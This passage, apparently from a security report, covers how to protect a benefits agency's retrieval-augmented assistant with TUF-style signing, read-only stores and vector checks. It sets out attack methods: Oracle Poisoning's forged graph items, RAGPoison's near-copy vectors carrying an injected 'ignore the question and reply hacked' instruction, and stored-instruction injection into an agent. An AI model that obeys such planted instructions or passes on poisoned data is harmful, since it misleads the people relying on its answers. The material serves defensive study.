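Software distributors have dealt with most of these problems for years. The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for distributing updates safely even when an attacker controls the download server or has stolen some of the keys. It divides the signing among four roles with separate keys. The agency could set them up like this:

| Role | What its key signs | Possible holder at the agency | Valid for |
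|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for all roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Three senior officials, any two of whom must sign, with keys kept offline | One year |
| Targets | The manifest of files and hashes | The content team | Two weeks |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every manifest | A publishing server | One week |
| Timestamp | A short statement of which version list is the latest | A server that signs a new statement every few hours | One day |

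(TUF's "snapshot" role signs a list of versions. It is unrelated to the copy of the corpus.)

The verifier stores the highest version number it has accepted and refuses anything lower, which stops rollback. If an attacker blocks new updates, the last timestamp expires within a day. The expiry does not show whether the cause is an attack or a broken cable, but the verifier can alert staff that its information is no longer fresh.

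To revoke a key, the officials sign a new root file that leaves it out. When the root keys change, TUF requires enough signatures from both the old set and the new one, so a verifier that trusts the old root file can safely move to the new file. An attacker who blocks all updates also keeps verifiers from learning of the revocation, but expiry dates limit how long that can last. TUF has no rule about embedding models, but it allows extra fields in the manifest, where the agency can record the model's details for its own program to check.

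Dividing the roles limits what a thief can do with one key. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal, because it must be on a server that signs automatically. A thief who has it can keep an old version looking current until the other files expire, but can't add a false document. Someone with only the content team's key can sign a false manifest, but verifiers will not accept it until the other two roles have also signed. This doesn't protect against a dishonest member of the content team if the publishing server signs whatever the team submits, because that member then gets the other signatures automatically.

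Short expiry periods leave little time to repair a failed server. If the limit is one day and the timestamp server fails on the Friday before a long weekend, every verifier's information will have expired by Saturday. The agency has to decide beforehand what the assistant should do then. The assistant could keep answering for a few days, with a notice giving the date of its information, and then direct people to a phone line. A one-day limit is impossible for a device that goes months without a connection, so its users have to accept older information.

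### The Raspberry Pi tests

Devices that work offline depend most heavily on these checks, because they cannot contact a server to find out whether their data is current. They can receive updates as knowledge packs, which are signed snapshots of passages, usually with their vectors. In October 2026, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested a pack of 950 passages from Wikipedia articles on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer.

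Computing the passages' vectors on the device took 28.8 minutes, while checking a finished pack took about 4.5 milliseconds, so it makes sense for the publisher to compute the vectors and for the device only to check the pack. The files were already in memory during the check, so a first read from a storage card would take longer. Loading the pack with the embedding model took another 2.7 seconds. At the same rates, the benefits agency's 70,000 passages would take about 35 hours to embed and about a third of a second to check.

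The researchers then compared two verifiers. The basic one accepted any pack with matching hashes and a signature from any key in its store, which held the publisher's current key and an older, revoked one. The layered one also checked the sequence number, expiry date, embedding model and whether the key was still valid. Both received nine kinds of bad update:

| Update offered to the device | Signature and hashes only | Layered checks |
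|---|---|---|
| Passage changed after signing | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Older version | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired version | Accepted | Rejected |
| Built for a different embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with the revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
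| Signed with the revoked key but labelled with the current key's identifier | Accepted | Rejected |

The basic verifier accepted six of the nine packs. The layered verifier rejected all nine and took only 0.02 milliseconds longer on a valid pack, so speed is no reason to leave out the extra checks. If the device had deleted the revoked key, the basic verifier would have accepted only four, because it would have rejected the two packs signed with that key as coming from an unknown signer.

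The researchers included the last row of the table because their own first verifier failed that test. The verifier tried every key in the store until one matched the signature, then checked whether the key named in the manifest was revoked. Someone with the stolen old key could sign a pack and name the current key in the manifest. The signature would match the old key, but the verifier would check only the current key for revocation, so the pack would pass. The researchers found the mistake during a review, changed the program to try only the key named in the manifest, and repeated all the tests. Because even people who had studied these attacks closely made this mistake, an agency has good reason to use an established TUF library instead of writing its own verifier.

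The perfect score shows that each check worked as its designers intended. It is weak evidence of how the program would handle attacks they did not think of, since the same people wrote the program and chose the nine attacks.

In November 2026, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested a stricter design in which updates change an existing pack. One key is enough to add a passage, but replacing or deleting one requires signatures from several editors. At the benefits agency, a thief with the content key could not rewrite the heating-grant passage, but could still add a second passage that contradicts it. Each update also identifies the previous update and lists its own changes, so the device can detect a missing update or an unlisted change. The design also uses a transparency log.

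These checks rejected all 12 structural attacks, those on the signatures, versions or permitted changes. The full test had 19 cases, including three legitimate updates, and 17 went as expected. In the other two, a filter that screens the content of new passages held back a harmless addition and mishandled a malicious one.

The two tests left out several things that a real attacker might try. In October, the researchers assumed that nobody could reset the sequence number stored on the device, forge an update to its list of trusted keys, or swap the files after they were checked but before they were loaded. They also did not test a power failure halfway through an update. Expiry depended on the device's clock, so an attacker who can set the clock back can keep an old pack in use. For convenience, they created the signing key on the device, whereas a real publisher would keep it elsewhere. They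 cut the network connection in software, and did not test infected USB sticks or dishonest staff with access to the device.

In November the researchers again assumed that the attacker could not alter the verifier's code or its trusted keys, and they left out attacks that only block the service. All the update cases were synthetic. The researchers did test false text in October, when they gave the device a correctly signed pack that contained it, and both verifiers accepted the pack. A signature alone also does not show that vectors match their text.

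Both researchers work for a company that develops software in this area, although they used open-source programs and released their code. They found no peer-reviewed study of rollback or withheld updates against RAG corpora, so there is little to compare their results with. The argument for version numbers and expiry dates is based mainly on experience with software updates, where the attacks are the same.

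### Who keeps the key

A stolen signing key defeats most of these checks, at least until the publisher notices. The agency can keep its most important keys in hardware that signs data without releasing the key, and require two people to approve each use. This suits the root keys, which officials may need only once or twice a year. Requiring approval is harder for a snapshot built every night, because either someone approves it every day, and may stop reading what they approve, or a server signs it unattended.

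Software publishers have tried to avoid long-lived keys. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes keyless signatures, which rely on a short-lived certificate that names the automated process that made the release. There is no permanent key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the automated process can still sign. The verifier also has to know which name to expect. Santos-Grueiro found that requiring the exact same name each time would raise an alarm for 75.8% of the software packages with at least two such signatures, largely because the names include a version label or branch that changes in normal use. A benefits agency should therefore check the parts of the name that identify the project and process, and ignore the version label.

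The study also shows how hard it is to recognise a stolen account from the way a release was published. In March 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library. One installation tool, pnpm, has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones had. In tests on the 1,000 most popular packages, the rule blocked 16, 14 of them because of a single genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. The rule caught 17 malicious releases, but Santos-Grueiro judged that attackers could have got 15 of them past it by adding the missing evidence.

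The agency will face the same difficulty when it has to correct a wrong payment rate on a Sunday. If an editor bypasses the usual process to get the correction out, the result will look like an attack. The agency would do better to set up an emergency key in advance, with two named holders, and list it in the root file.

In the same study, refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases in past attacks. A popular package has many users who may spot a problem during that day. An agency's private corpus has no such users, so a delay will help only if the agency's own staff use the time to look at the changes. The delay also keeps an urgent correction from the public for a day.

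### Signatures that must last for years

A device installing an update needs a signature that nobody can forge at the time of installation. The agency may also need to prove in 2034 what its assistant was using in 2026, and anyone who can forge signatures by then could produce a false 2026 snapshot that passes the check. The problem is more immediate for a device that stays in use for ten years if it has a built-in root key that nobody can replace.

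The Raspberry Pi tests used Ed25519, a common and fast signature scheme based on elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could work out an Ed25519 private key from the public one. No such machine exists yet, but several governments want organisations to switch to quantum-resistant schemes well before one does. NSA and its partners worded their advice on these schemes for data used in training and other steps that change a model's settings. An agency that needs its records of retrieved documents to last has the same reason to follow that advice.

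On 2 December 2026, the NSA (2026) told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. But US agencies said these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Eight technology companies backed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

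Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models. According to Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now intend to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They are withholding their methods, and Soghoian notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the government has not said which algorithms are affected. The benefits agency therefore cannot find out whether the scheme it uses is affected.

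*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order has moved the deadline for federal bodies from 2035 to 2030. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommended a "measured approach" for most users. Corpus signing is one of the easier uses to switch to these algorithms, because the agency controls both the publisher and the verifier.

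The size of the new signatures is hardly an obstacle either. An Ed25519 signature takes up 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, needs 2,420, a trivial difference for one signature on a manifest. If the agency signed each of its 70,000 passages separately, switching to ML-DSA would increase the total size of the signatures from about 4.5 megabytes to about 169 megabytes, which is another reason to sign one manifest that covers them all.

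ML-DSA may have weaknesses of its own. It relies on mathematical structures called lattices, which Anthropic published research on in late November. Otto reports that the company found no practical way to break the standard but is "somewhat less confident" in its mathematics over the long run. Anthropic describes the weaknesses announced in December as unrelated to that research. NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, which depends only on hash functions. Its signatures are larger (7,856 bytes for a common version) and slower to make, but size and speed matter little for one manifest a night. A cautious agency could sign each manifest with both schemes and have the verifier require both signatures. A forger would then have to break both schemes, which rely on unrelated mathematics.

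The agency should expect to replace whichever algorithm it chooses one day. The verifier's list of trusted keys should state which algorithm goes with each key. If the verifier takes the algorithm from the manifest, an attacker can name an old, broken one. The first Raspberry Pi verifier had a similar flaw, because it accepted the revoked key under another key's name.

The agency can keep old snapshots verifiable by signing their manifests again with the new scheme and entering them in a transparency log whose roots outsiders have copied. It has to do this while the old signatures are still trustworthy, because a signature made in 2034 proves only that the manifest existed in 2034.

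## How does a read-only retrieval store limit tampering while the system runs?

Signature checks happen before the assistant loads a snapshot. Once the passages and vectors are in a running database, a contractor with the database password can change them, and the signed files on another disk will still pass every check. A read-only retrieval store guards against this by having one service build and test each new index and allowing the assistant only to search the finished copy.

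### Releasing a new index

Suppose the assistant is using snapshot 212 and editors have since changed 40 documents. The agency could release snapshot 213 in five steps:

1. A build service turns the approved documents into a new index on a machine that the assistant cannot reach.
2. A test program puts a few hundred questions to the new index and checks that it returns the right passages, including the one with the heating-grant deadline. It also counts the differences from the last index. If editors changed 40 documents and 9,000 passages differ, someone should find out why before going further.
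3. The holder of the signing key reviews the changes and signs the manifest.
4. A release service checks the signature, loads the new index into the live database beside the old one, and switches the assistant over.
5. The old index stays in the database for a week or two, in case the new one turns out to be faulty.

The switch takes almost no time if the assistant searches under an alias, a fixed name such as "current-guidance" that points to one index at a time, because the release service only has to change where the alias points. The documentation for Weaviate, a vector database, describes a similar procedure for replacing a collection (a named set of records). The old collection keeps answering queries while the new one fills up, and staff delete the old collection only after checking the new one.

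Going back to the old index is just as quick, but a verifier that refuses lower version numbers will reject an honest rollback as well as an attack. So the agency should republish the contents of snapshot 212 as snapshot 214, with a new signature and expiry date. This takes minutes because nobody has to rebuild anything.

The accounts might have these permissions:

| Account | Approved documents | Build machine | Live database |
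|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | None | None | Search only |
| Build service | Read | Write | None |
| Editors | Write, with a colleague's approval | Search, for testing | None |
| Release service | None | Read finished indexes | Load a new index and switch the alias |
| Database administrator | None | Full | Full |

The assistant is the program an attacker is most likely to take over, because it handles text from strangers all day, and it has the weakest account. The release service can write to the live database, but it runs for a few minutes a night and takes no input from the public. The contractor isn't in the table because they no longer need a standing password. If a repair requires write access, the administrator can issue a key that expires the same evening.

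### Four ways to enforce it

The agency can block writes in the database, the operating system or the underlying storage. It can also keep the data in a versioned table, which preserves earlier versions when someone changes the data. Someone can override nearly all of these measures.

| Method | What it prevents | Who can still override it |
|---|---|---|
| Database roles | Writes from accounts with read-only keys | Anyone with the admin key or control of the database's machine |
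| File system mounted read-only | Writes by ordinary programs on that machine | The machine's administrator, or anyone who can write to the same disk from another machine |
| Locked storage, governance mode | Deleting or overwriting a stored version before a set date | Users with a special permission |
| Locked storage, compliance mode | The same | Nobody, except by deleting the whole cloud account |
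| Versioned tables | Losing the earlier version when someone makes a change | Anyone who can run the table's clean-up commands or delete the files underneath |

Database roles are the easiest to set up, but administrators have to turn them on. According to *Security & Access Control*, part of the manual for Qdrant, another vector database, a self-hosted copy accepts requests from anyone who can reach it until someone configures a key. (Qdrant's cloud service requires a key from the start.) The administrator can then issue read-only keys and keys that work on a single collection.

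The admin key is also the secret that signs the single-collection keys, so anyone who knows it can make new ones without contacting the database. If the agency's staff create a single-collection key without the access-level field, Qdrant gives it full access.

Qdrant can log every request that needs authorisation, but this logging is also off by default. When it is on, the standard settings keep only the seven most recent daily files. The agency should copy these files to another machine, because people often notice a wrong answer more than a week after the tampering that caused it. Two people who share the admin key also look the same in the log, except perhaps for their network addresses.

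Mounting a file system read-only makes the operating system reject writes to it. This helps if an attacker takes over the assistant's program but not the whole machine. It works well for an index that a program loads from a file. But many databases write temporary files or logs even when they only answer searches, so the agency would have to find out whether its database can run on a read-only file system.

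Cloud storage can lock files for a set period. *Locking objects with Object Lock*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes two modes. In governance mode, users with a particular permission can remove the lock. AWS's web console sends the override request by default, so a deletion by one of these users goes through. In compliance mode, not even the account's most powerful user can delete the file or shorten the period. But if a charity's guide turns out to contain a claimant's name, the agency can't erase it until the lock expires, which is a reason to lock snapshots for weeks rather than years.

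Even a compliance lock protects only one version of a file. Anyone with ordinary write permission can upload a new file under the same name, and a program that requests the file by name will normally get the new one. An ordinary delete request also appears to succeed, because the storage service adds a marker that hides the locked version. The agency's release service should therefore request the exact version it expects and check the file's hash.

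Apache Iceberg and Delta Lake are open-source formats for large tables. Each write creates a new version of the table and leaves the old one in place for a while. The agency could keep its passages and vectors in such a table and build the search index from it. In Iceberg, a writer finishes a change by swapping a pointer from the table's old description to the new one. According to the *Iceberg Table Spec*, a program that is already reading stays on the version it loaded until it refreshes. Staff can also build a new version on a separate "audit branch", test it there, and then switch to it by moving the main branch forward, as Apache Iceberg's documentation on branches shows.

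These formats record changes better than they prevent them. Apache Iceberg's *Spark Procedures* lists a command that makes any stored version current, even one that is not an ancestor of the present version. Another command deletes old versions, by default those more than five days old. It keeps tagged versions, so the agency should tag each version it releases.

Delta Lake keeps a history of who made each change and when. However, the user's name is blank in all six rows of the sample history in Delta Lake's *Table utility commands*, so the agency should check that its own setup records the name. By default, the history lasts 30 days, but the clean-up command deletes unused files after seven. So in the third week after an edit, staff may be able to see that someone changed a passage but not what it said before. Delta Lake also has an append-only setting, off by default, that blocks edits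 and deletions but not false additions.

A read-only key for the assistant and a compliance lock on each signed snapshot would provide most of the benefits agency's protection against tampering. The key stops the most likely attacker from changing the store, and the lock guarantees a clean copy to restore if someone gets around that restriction.

### Oracle Poisoning

The best evidence on what write access allows comes from *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers attacked a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. The graph held about 42 million items describing software code, and AI agents consulted it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. All users reached the graph through one shared database session that could write as well as read, so anyone who could log in could change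 what every agent saw.

The researchers designed six attacks. Five added a total of 19 false items to the graph, and the researchers later removed these items. One item was a fake "version 99.0.1" of a software package, which the agent then reported as the latest version. The sixth attack changed the labels on an existing function, without adding any items, so that the security team appeared to have reviewed it.

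In the main test, three false items made it look as if a program cleaned its users' input before passing it to a database, but the cleaning function did not exist. The researchers then asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whether the program was safe from SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in such input. Each model had 30 trials. One trial timed out, and the model accepted the false claim in the other 269. These trials used a tool that gave the same reply to every query, but the results were consistent when the researchers repeated the test with a live database.

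The perfect score depends partly on how the answers were scored and how the question was phrased. Six hedged answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were counted as acceptance, and without them that model's rate is 80%. The question also asked for a yes or no. When the researchers instead asked three models for a general analysis of the program's security, the acceptance rates were 3%, 7% and 55%. People ask a benefits assistant many yes-or-no questions, such as whether they can still claim in April.

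The quality of the forgery also mattered. Items with suspicious names fooled none of the three models in that test, items with small mistakes fooled them 15–32% of the time, and competent forgeries fooled them every time. The models did resist one attack, which presented plainly insecure code as standard practice, because they recognised the code as bad whatever the graph showed. That kind of resistance wouldn't protect the heating-grant page, because 30 April looks as plausible as 31 March.

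GPT-5.1 always rejected the false data when the researchers pasted it into the question as text, and always accepted it when it came from a tool. An agency that tests a model by pasting in false passages may therefore overestimate how well the model resists false data in use. The companies have since released newer models, whose rates may differ. The researchers also did not test people, who might well have believed the same forgeries.

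Most of the defences that rely on the model's judgment did poorly:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Instructing the model to verify all tool replies | No measurable effect |
| Asking it in general terms to reconsider | It raised doubts about genuine data as often as about false data |
| Asking whether a particular item was planted | It caught 97–100% of false items, but the person asking had to know which item to name |
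| Showing earlier and later versions of the data | It exposed new items, but models accepted changed labels 97–100% of the time |
| Adding a tool that searches the actual code | Two models stopped trusting the false item, and a third still did in two of eight trials |

The last result is promising, but it comes from only ten trials per model, and the second tool returned a clear "not found". A benefits assistant has no equally definitive source to check unless it can look up the council's live page.

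Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend read-only access as the main barrier. It blocks direct changes through the agents' connection whichever model the agency uses, and usually takes one configuration change. They also propose attaching a signed record of origin to every item so an agent could see that a changed label had no valid source, but they have not tested this.

### RAGPoison

The attack in *RAGPoison* (2025), from the security company Snyk, is closer to the benefits agency's situation because it targets a vector database. Snyk loaded *Alice in Wonderland* into Qdrant as 179 passages, each with a vector of 384 numbers. The demonstration assumed that the attacker could write to the database, which is realistic for an unsecured copy of Qdrant.

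The attacker first downloads every vector. A program then makes near-copies of each one by raising or lowering a single number by 0.0001 or 0.00001. This gives four copies for each of the 384 numbers, or 1,536 per passage and 274,944 in all. The attacker pairs every copy with an instruction to ignore the question and reply "hacked", in place of text from the book. For almost any question, some copies of a passage's vector are slightly closer to the question than the original, so they take its place in the search results.

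Creating and inserting the copies took about 80 seconds. Google's Gemini 2.0 then followed the planted instruction, but Gemini 2.5, given the same text, did not. The demonstration is therefore better evidence that an attacker can control what the search returns than that an attacker can control the answer. Gemini 2.5 might still repeat a false deadline, because it contains no instruction to ignore.

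Surrounding all 70,000 of the agency's passages in the same way would take about 108 million copies and, at Snyk's speed, nearly nine hours. Someone might notice the database growing to 1,500 times its size, but an attacker who only cares about the heating grant needs only 1,536 copies, which take about half a second to add.

A read-only store would have stopped both attacks at the same point:

| Step | Oracle Poisoning | RAGPoison | Would read-only access block it? |
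|---|---|---|---|
| Study the store | Look up how the graph names its items | Download all the vectors | No |
| Prepare the false data | Invent items that fit in | Compute the near-copies | No, because this happens on the attacker's computer |
| Write it to the store | Add or relabel items | Insert the copies | Yes |
| Wait for a query | An agent asks about the code | A user asks about the book | Nothing false is there to find |

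This holds only if the agency takes the old write password away from everyone who had it. Snyk also recommends that the system compute all vectors itself, so that people who submit documents can't choose where those documents appear in search results. The agency's build service already does this, because charities send it text, not vectors.

### What remains open

A read-only store does not protect against false text that arrives through the sources, such as an edit to the council's page. Several ways to tamper from inside the agency also remain.

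Database administrators can still change the live index. The agency can require a second person's approval for using the admin key. To detect changes afterwards, a program with a read-only key could compare the live database with the signed snapshot every hour. It should compare the passages by their hashes, but hashes may not work for the vectors. Qdrant's *Collections* explains that the database rescales vectors on upload when it uses cosine similarity, a common measure of closeness, so the stored numbers can differ from the signed ones without tampering. The program should also count the records, which would expose near-copies like Snyk's.

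An attacker who controls the build service can put false passages into snapshot 213 before anyone signs it. The test questions may not cover those passages, so catching them depends largely on whether the signer reads the list of changes. The build machine needs at least as much protection as the live database, and it should not be a general-purpose server that many staff can log in to.

Someone who can move the alias can bring back last year's deadlines by pointing it at an old index, without changing any index. AI agents can sometimes move aliases too. PyPI's *Qdrant MCP* describes a set of 58 tools that lets an agent manage a Qdrant database, including tools that switch aliases. One setting removes every tool that changes data, but it is safer to give the agent a read-only key as well, which still blocks changes if the setting is wrong. The agency could also do without an alias and put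 the exact name of each new index in the assistant's configuration, but every release would then require a restart.

If the assistant caches its answers to common questions, it may keep giving the old deadline after the new index is live. Anyone who can write to the cache can also change an answer without touching the index. The agency can store the snapshot number with each cached answer and discard answers from earlier snapshots. It should also restrict write access to the cache as strictly as access to the index.

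The last route runs through the assistant itself, if it can do more than answer. Suppose the agency lets it correct mistakes in leaflets when users report them. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes how text stored in a database can contain instructions that a model later reads and acts on. A planted passage could tell the assistant to "correct" the deadline in the agency's own leaflet, and the next build would then pick up the false date from a trusted source. The live index would have been read-only throughout. To prevent this, the agency can let the assistant suggest corrections to an editor but give it no account that can change the documents. (Agents that need a memory have to write somewhere, which requires other protections.)

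### What it costs

Storing nightly versions of a 70,000-passage corpus is cheap. Qdrant uses four bytes for each number in a vector by default, so the vectors take up about 108 megabytes at 384 numbers per vector, or 287 megabytes at 1,024. Fourteen nightly versions at the larger size need about four gigabytes, plus the text and the search structures. At that vector size, a corpus of a billion passages would need about four terabytes per copy, and keeping two copies ready to search would be expensive.

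Qdrant's guide to changing embedding models describes a method that needs no second collection because it adds the new vectors to the existing one. But a program then has to write to the live collection throughout the change, which the agency wanted to avoid. The guide's other method uses two collections and sends every incoming update to both until the new one is ready. The agency doesn't need to duplicate updates this way because it builds from a fixed snapshot and no updates arrive in the meantime.

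Delay is the larger drawback. If builds run at 3 a.m. and an editor corrects the heating-grant deadline at 9 a.m., the assistant gives the wrong date for another 18 hours. GOV.UK Chat's index avoids this wait because it gets a message whenever someone publishes a page. The agency can shorten the delay with an extra build. At about seven passages per document, 40 changed documents need only 280 new vectors, and the build service can copy the rest from the last snapshot. Testing, reading the changes and signing take most of the remaining time. If staff skip those steps under pressure, the read-only store protects very little.

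Until the next index is live, an editor could add the incorrect passage to a short list of blocked passages, and the assistant would leave it out of its answers. Someone who misused the list could hide the correct deadline but could not insert a false one.

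## Does a signature on the text also protect the search index?

A read-only store keeps the vectors as they were when someone signed them, which doesn't help if they were already wrong. Suppose the benefits agency has two genuine pages about the winter heating grant. This winter's page gives the deadline as 31 March. Last winter's page, which the agency keeps for people appealing old decisions, gives 15 March. Someone who controls the build machine leaves the text of both pages alone but moves the vector of last winter's page closer to the questions people ask about the deadline.

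The build machine then hashes the vector file as usual, the key holder signs the manifest, and every check passes. An editor who looks for changed passages finds none. The assistant now finds last winter's page first and may tell claimants that the deadline was 15 March. The signature covers both the text and the vectors, but it does not show that the vectors came from the text.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis studied this gap in *Signed but Steerable*, the November 2026 paper that also tested layered checks on updates. They assume an attacker who can deliver a pack or index with valid signatures, such as a dishonest insider, a hacked publisher or someone who can write to the vector store. All the text passes review, including any passages the attacker adds, but the attacker chooses the vectors. The attacker knows the embedding model, which is usually public, and in the worst case knows the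 exact question a user will ask. The attacker has no access to the verifier's own copy of the model or its settings.

The researchers compared five kinds of verifier. One checks nothing and another checks only the signature, so both accept any vectors an attacker supplies. The other three recompute each vector from its text. The first of these accepts a shipped vector that is close enough to the recomputed one, the second accepts only a vector that matches it in every bit, and the third accepts only a matching compressed version.

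### Why honest machines disagree

Requiring an exact match would be simplest, but vectors that nobody has tampered with often fail it because computers round their results. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008 and rounds that up to 1.01. Real machines keep many more digits, but *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that different hardware adds numbers in different orders and so rounds differently.

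In *Valori*, Gudur (2025) ran the same embedding program on a Windows PC and a MacBook. All five numbers Gudur compared differed in their last bits, although the vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction. Results from a single set-up can be much more consistent. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran three embedding models five times in each of eight configurations, and every configuration reproduced its own vectors exactly. Switching to a less precise number format changed the vectors slightly.

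The hardware has to match closely, though. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a document system designed to give identical results every time. A second machine with the same model of graphics processor (GPU) reproduced the vectors for all 337 documents, but a different GPU model did not reproduce the full set for any of them.

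These rounding differences are tiny, at most 0.04 degrees between a PC and a Raspberry Pi in Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's measurements. Differences are much larger when a device calculates with 8-bit integers to save time. This rotated the vectors of one small model, MiniLM, by a median of about 17 degrees. A verifier therefore needs a tolerance to avoid rejecting correctly computed vectors, but it will then also accept vectors that an attacker has changed by any amount within that tolerance.

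### The margin law

Search software often measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle grows. A verifier with tolerance τ accepts a shipped vector if the cosine between it and the recomputed vector is at least τ, so the shipped vector can be wrong by any angle up to α = arccos τ and still pass.

Let θ_g be the angle between a question and the right passage, and θ_c the angle between the question and the closest wrong passage, its rival. If the right passage normally ranks first, its lead is the margin:

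m = θ_c − θ_g

The attacker's best move is to turn the rival's vector straight towards the question by the full α. The rival's angle falls to θ_c − α (or to zero, if α is larger than θ_c). It takes first place when θ_c − α < θ_g, which is the same as m < α. Over a set of questions Q, the share that an attacker can hijack is therefore

HR(τ) = (number of questions with m < arccos τ) / |Q|

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this the margin law. Suppose the right passage is 40 degrees from the question and the rival is 45 degrees away, a margin of 5 degrees. A tolerance of 0.99 allows an error of 8.11 degrees, so the attacker can bring the rival to 36.89 degrees and put it first. A tolerance of 0.999 allows only 2.56 degrees, so the rival gets no closer than 42.44 degrees and stays second.

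That second result assumes that the attacker moves only one vector. If the attacker also turns the right passage away by 2.56 degrees, to 42.56 degrees, the rival narrowly outranks it. The published figures count only attacks that move one vector, so they understate what an attacker who controls every vector can do.

The law matched simulated attacks exactly at every tolerance tested, as expected, because it follows from geometry. An agency can use it to calculate its own exposure from unaltered vectors and a log of real questions, without running an attack.

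### How many questions are exposed

The main test used 950 Wikipedia passages, the questions people had written about them, and two embedding models, BGE-M3 and the smaller MiniLM. The last two columns show results for an attacker who knows other questions about the same passage but not the wording of the one being tested.

| Tolerance | Angle allowed | BGE-M3 | MiniLM | BGE-M3, wording unknown | MiniLM, wording unknown |
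|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.95 | 18.19° | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2% | 44.0% |

Even a cosine tolerance of 0.99 exposes more than half the questions with either model. The percentages cover only questions whose right passage ranks first when no vector has been tampered with, which was 78% of the answerable questions with BGE-M3 and 70% with MiniLM. Of all answerable questions, a tolerance of 0.99 exposes about 58% with BGE-M3.

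The last row uses the tolerance a verifier would need to accept 99.9% of honest MiniLM vectors computed with 8-bit integers on the Raspberry Pi. Nobody measured the equivalent for BGE-M3, so its figure in that row is only what the same angle would allow. The researchers also tested four other collections, including medical and financial texts. At this tolerance, 98.7–100% of questions in each of the five collections were exposed, because the right passage usually leads by only a few degrees, with median margins of 2.1 to 7.4 degrees.

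### Compressed indexes

Large databases often compress their vectors to save memory. Scalar quantisation rounds each number to one of 256 fixed levels when it uses eight bits, or one of 16 when it uses four. Product quantisation cuts the vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the position of the closest entry in a shared list called the codebook. Binary storage keeps only the sign of each number.

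An auditor who compares a compressed vector with a recomputed one has to allow for the error that compression adds. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set the tolerance just wide enough to accept every honest vector and applied the margin law to the five collections and two models:

| Storage format | Bits per number | Largest honest error | Questions exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-precision numbers | 16 | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
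| Scalar, 256 levels | 8 | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
| Scalar, 16 levels | 4 | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 1 | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Binary | 1 | 41–47° | 100% |

They then attacked an index of 57,638 financial documents, which they built with the open-source search library FAISS and compressed with product quantisation. For each of 60 randomly chosen questions, they took an irrelevant document ranked between 11th and 60th and changed its codes to raise its score, while keeping the altered vector within the auditor's tolerance of about 38 degrees. All 60 altered vectors passed the audit, and 15 of the documents (25%) ranked first. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 37%.

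The margin law puts exposure in this index at 100%, but it assumes that the attacker can promote the closest rival and choose any vector within the tolerance. The real attack had to promote a document from further down the list using only codebook entries. It also chose those entries by a simple method, so a better attack might succeed more often.

### When exposure causes harm

If a corpus contains two copies of the same page, the slightest change to a vector can put one copy above the other. Under the margin law, this counts as a hijack, but the user gets the same text. In one collection of arguments, 23 questions were exposed with BGE-M3 at a tolerance of 0.04 degrees, and for 18 of them the rival was an exact copy of the right document. Across the five collections, exposure at that tolerance was as high as 5.5%, but at most 1.2% without the exact copies.

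Near-copies are a bigger concern for the benefits agency. This winter's heating-grant page and last winter's may have almost the same wording, and therefore almost the same vector, but different deadlines. An attacker could swap their order in the search results while staying within even a very strict tolerance. The agency can reduce this risk by removing old pages from the index or filtering them out of searches by date.

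The law also counts each question separately, so one altered index would not necessarily hijack every exposed question at once. A passage that no longer ranks first usually stays among the few that the language model reads, so the model may still find the right answer.

To measure actual harm, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis ran 100 answerable questions through a small language model on a Raspberry Pi. For each question they added one passage, an editorial note stating that the requested information was not in the collection. They gave the note a vector as close to the question as necessary, while staying within the verifier's tolerance. The model read the top three passages.

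| Check on vectors | Note reached the top three | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 75% | 13% |
| Tolerance of 0.999 | 2% | 74% | 13% |
| Tolerance of 0.904 | 94% | 39% | 50% |

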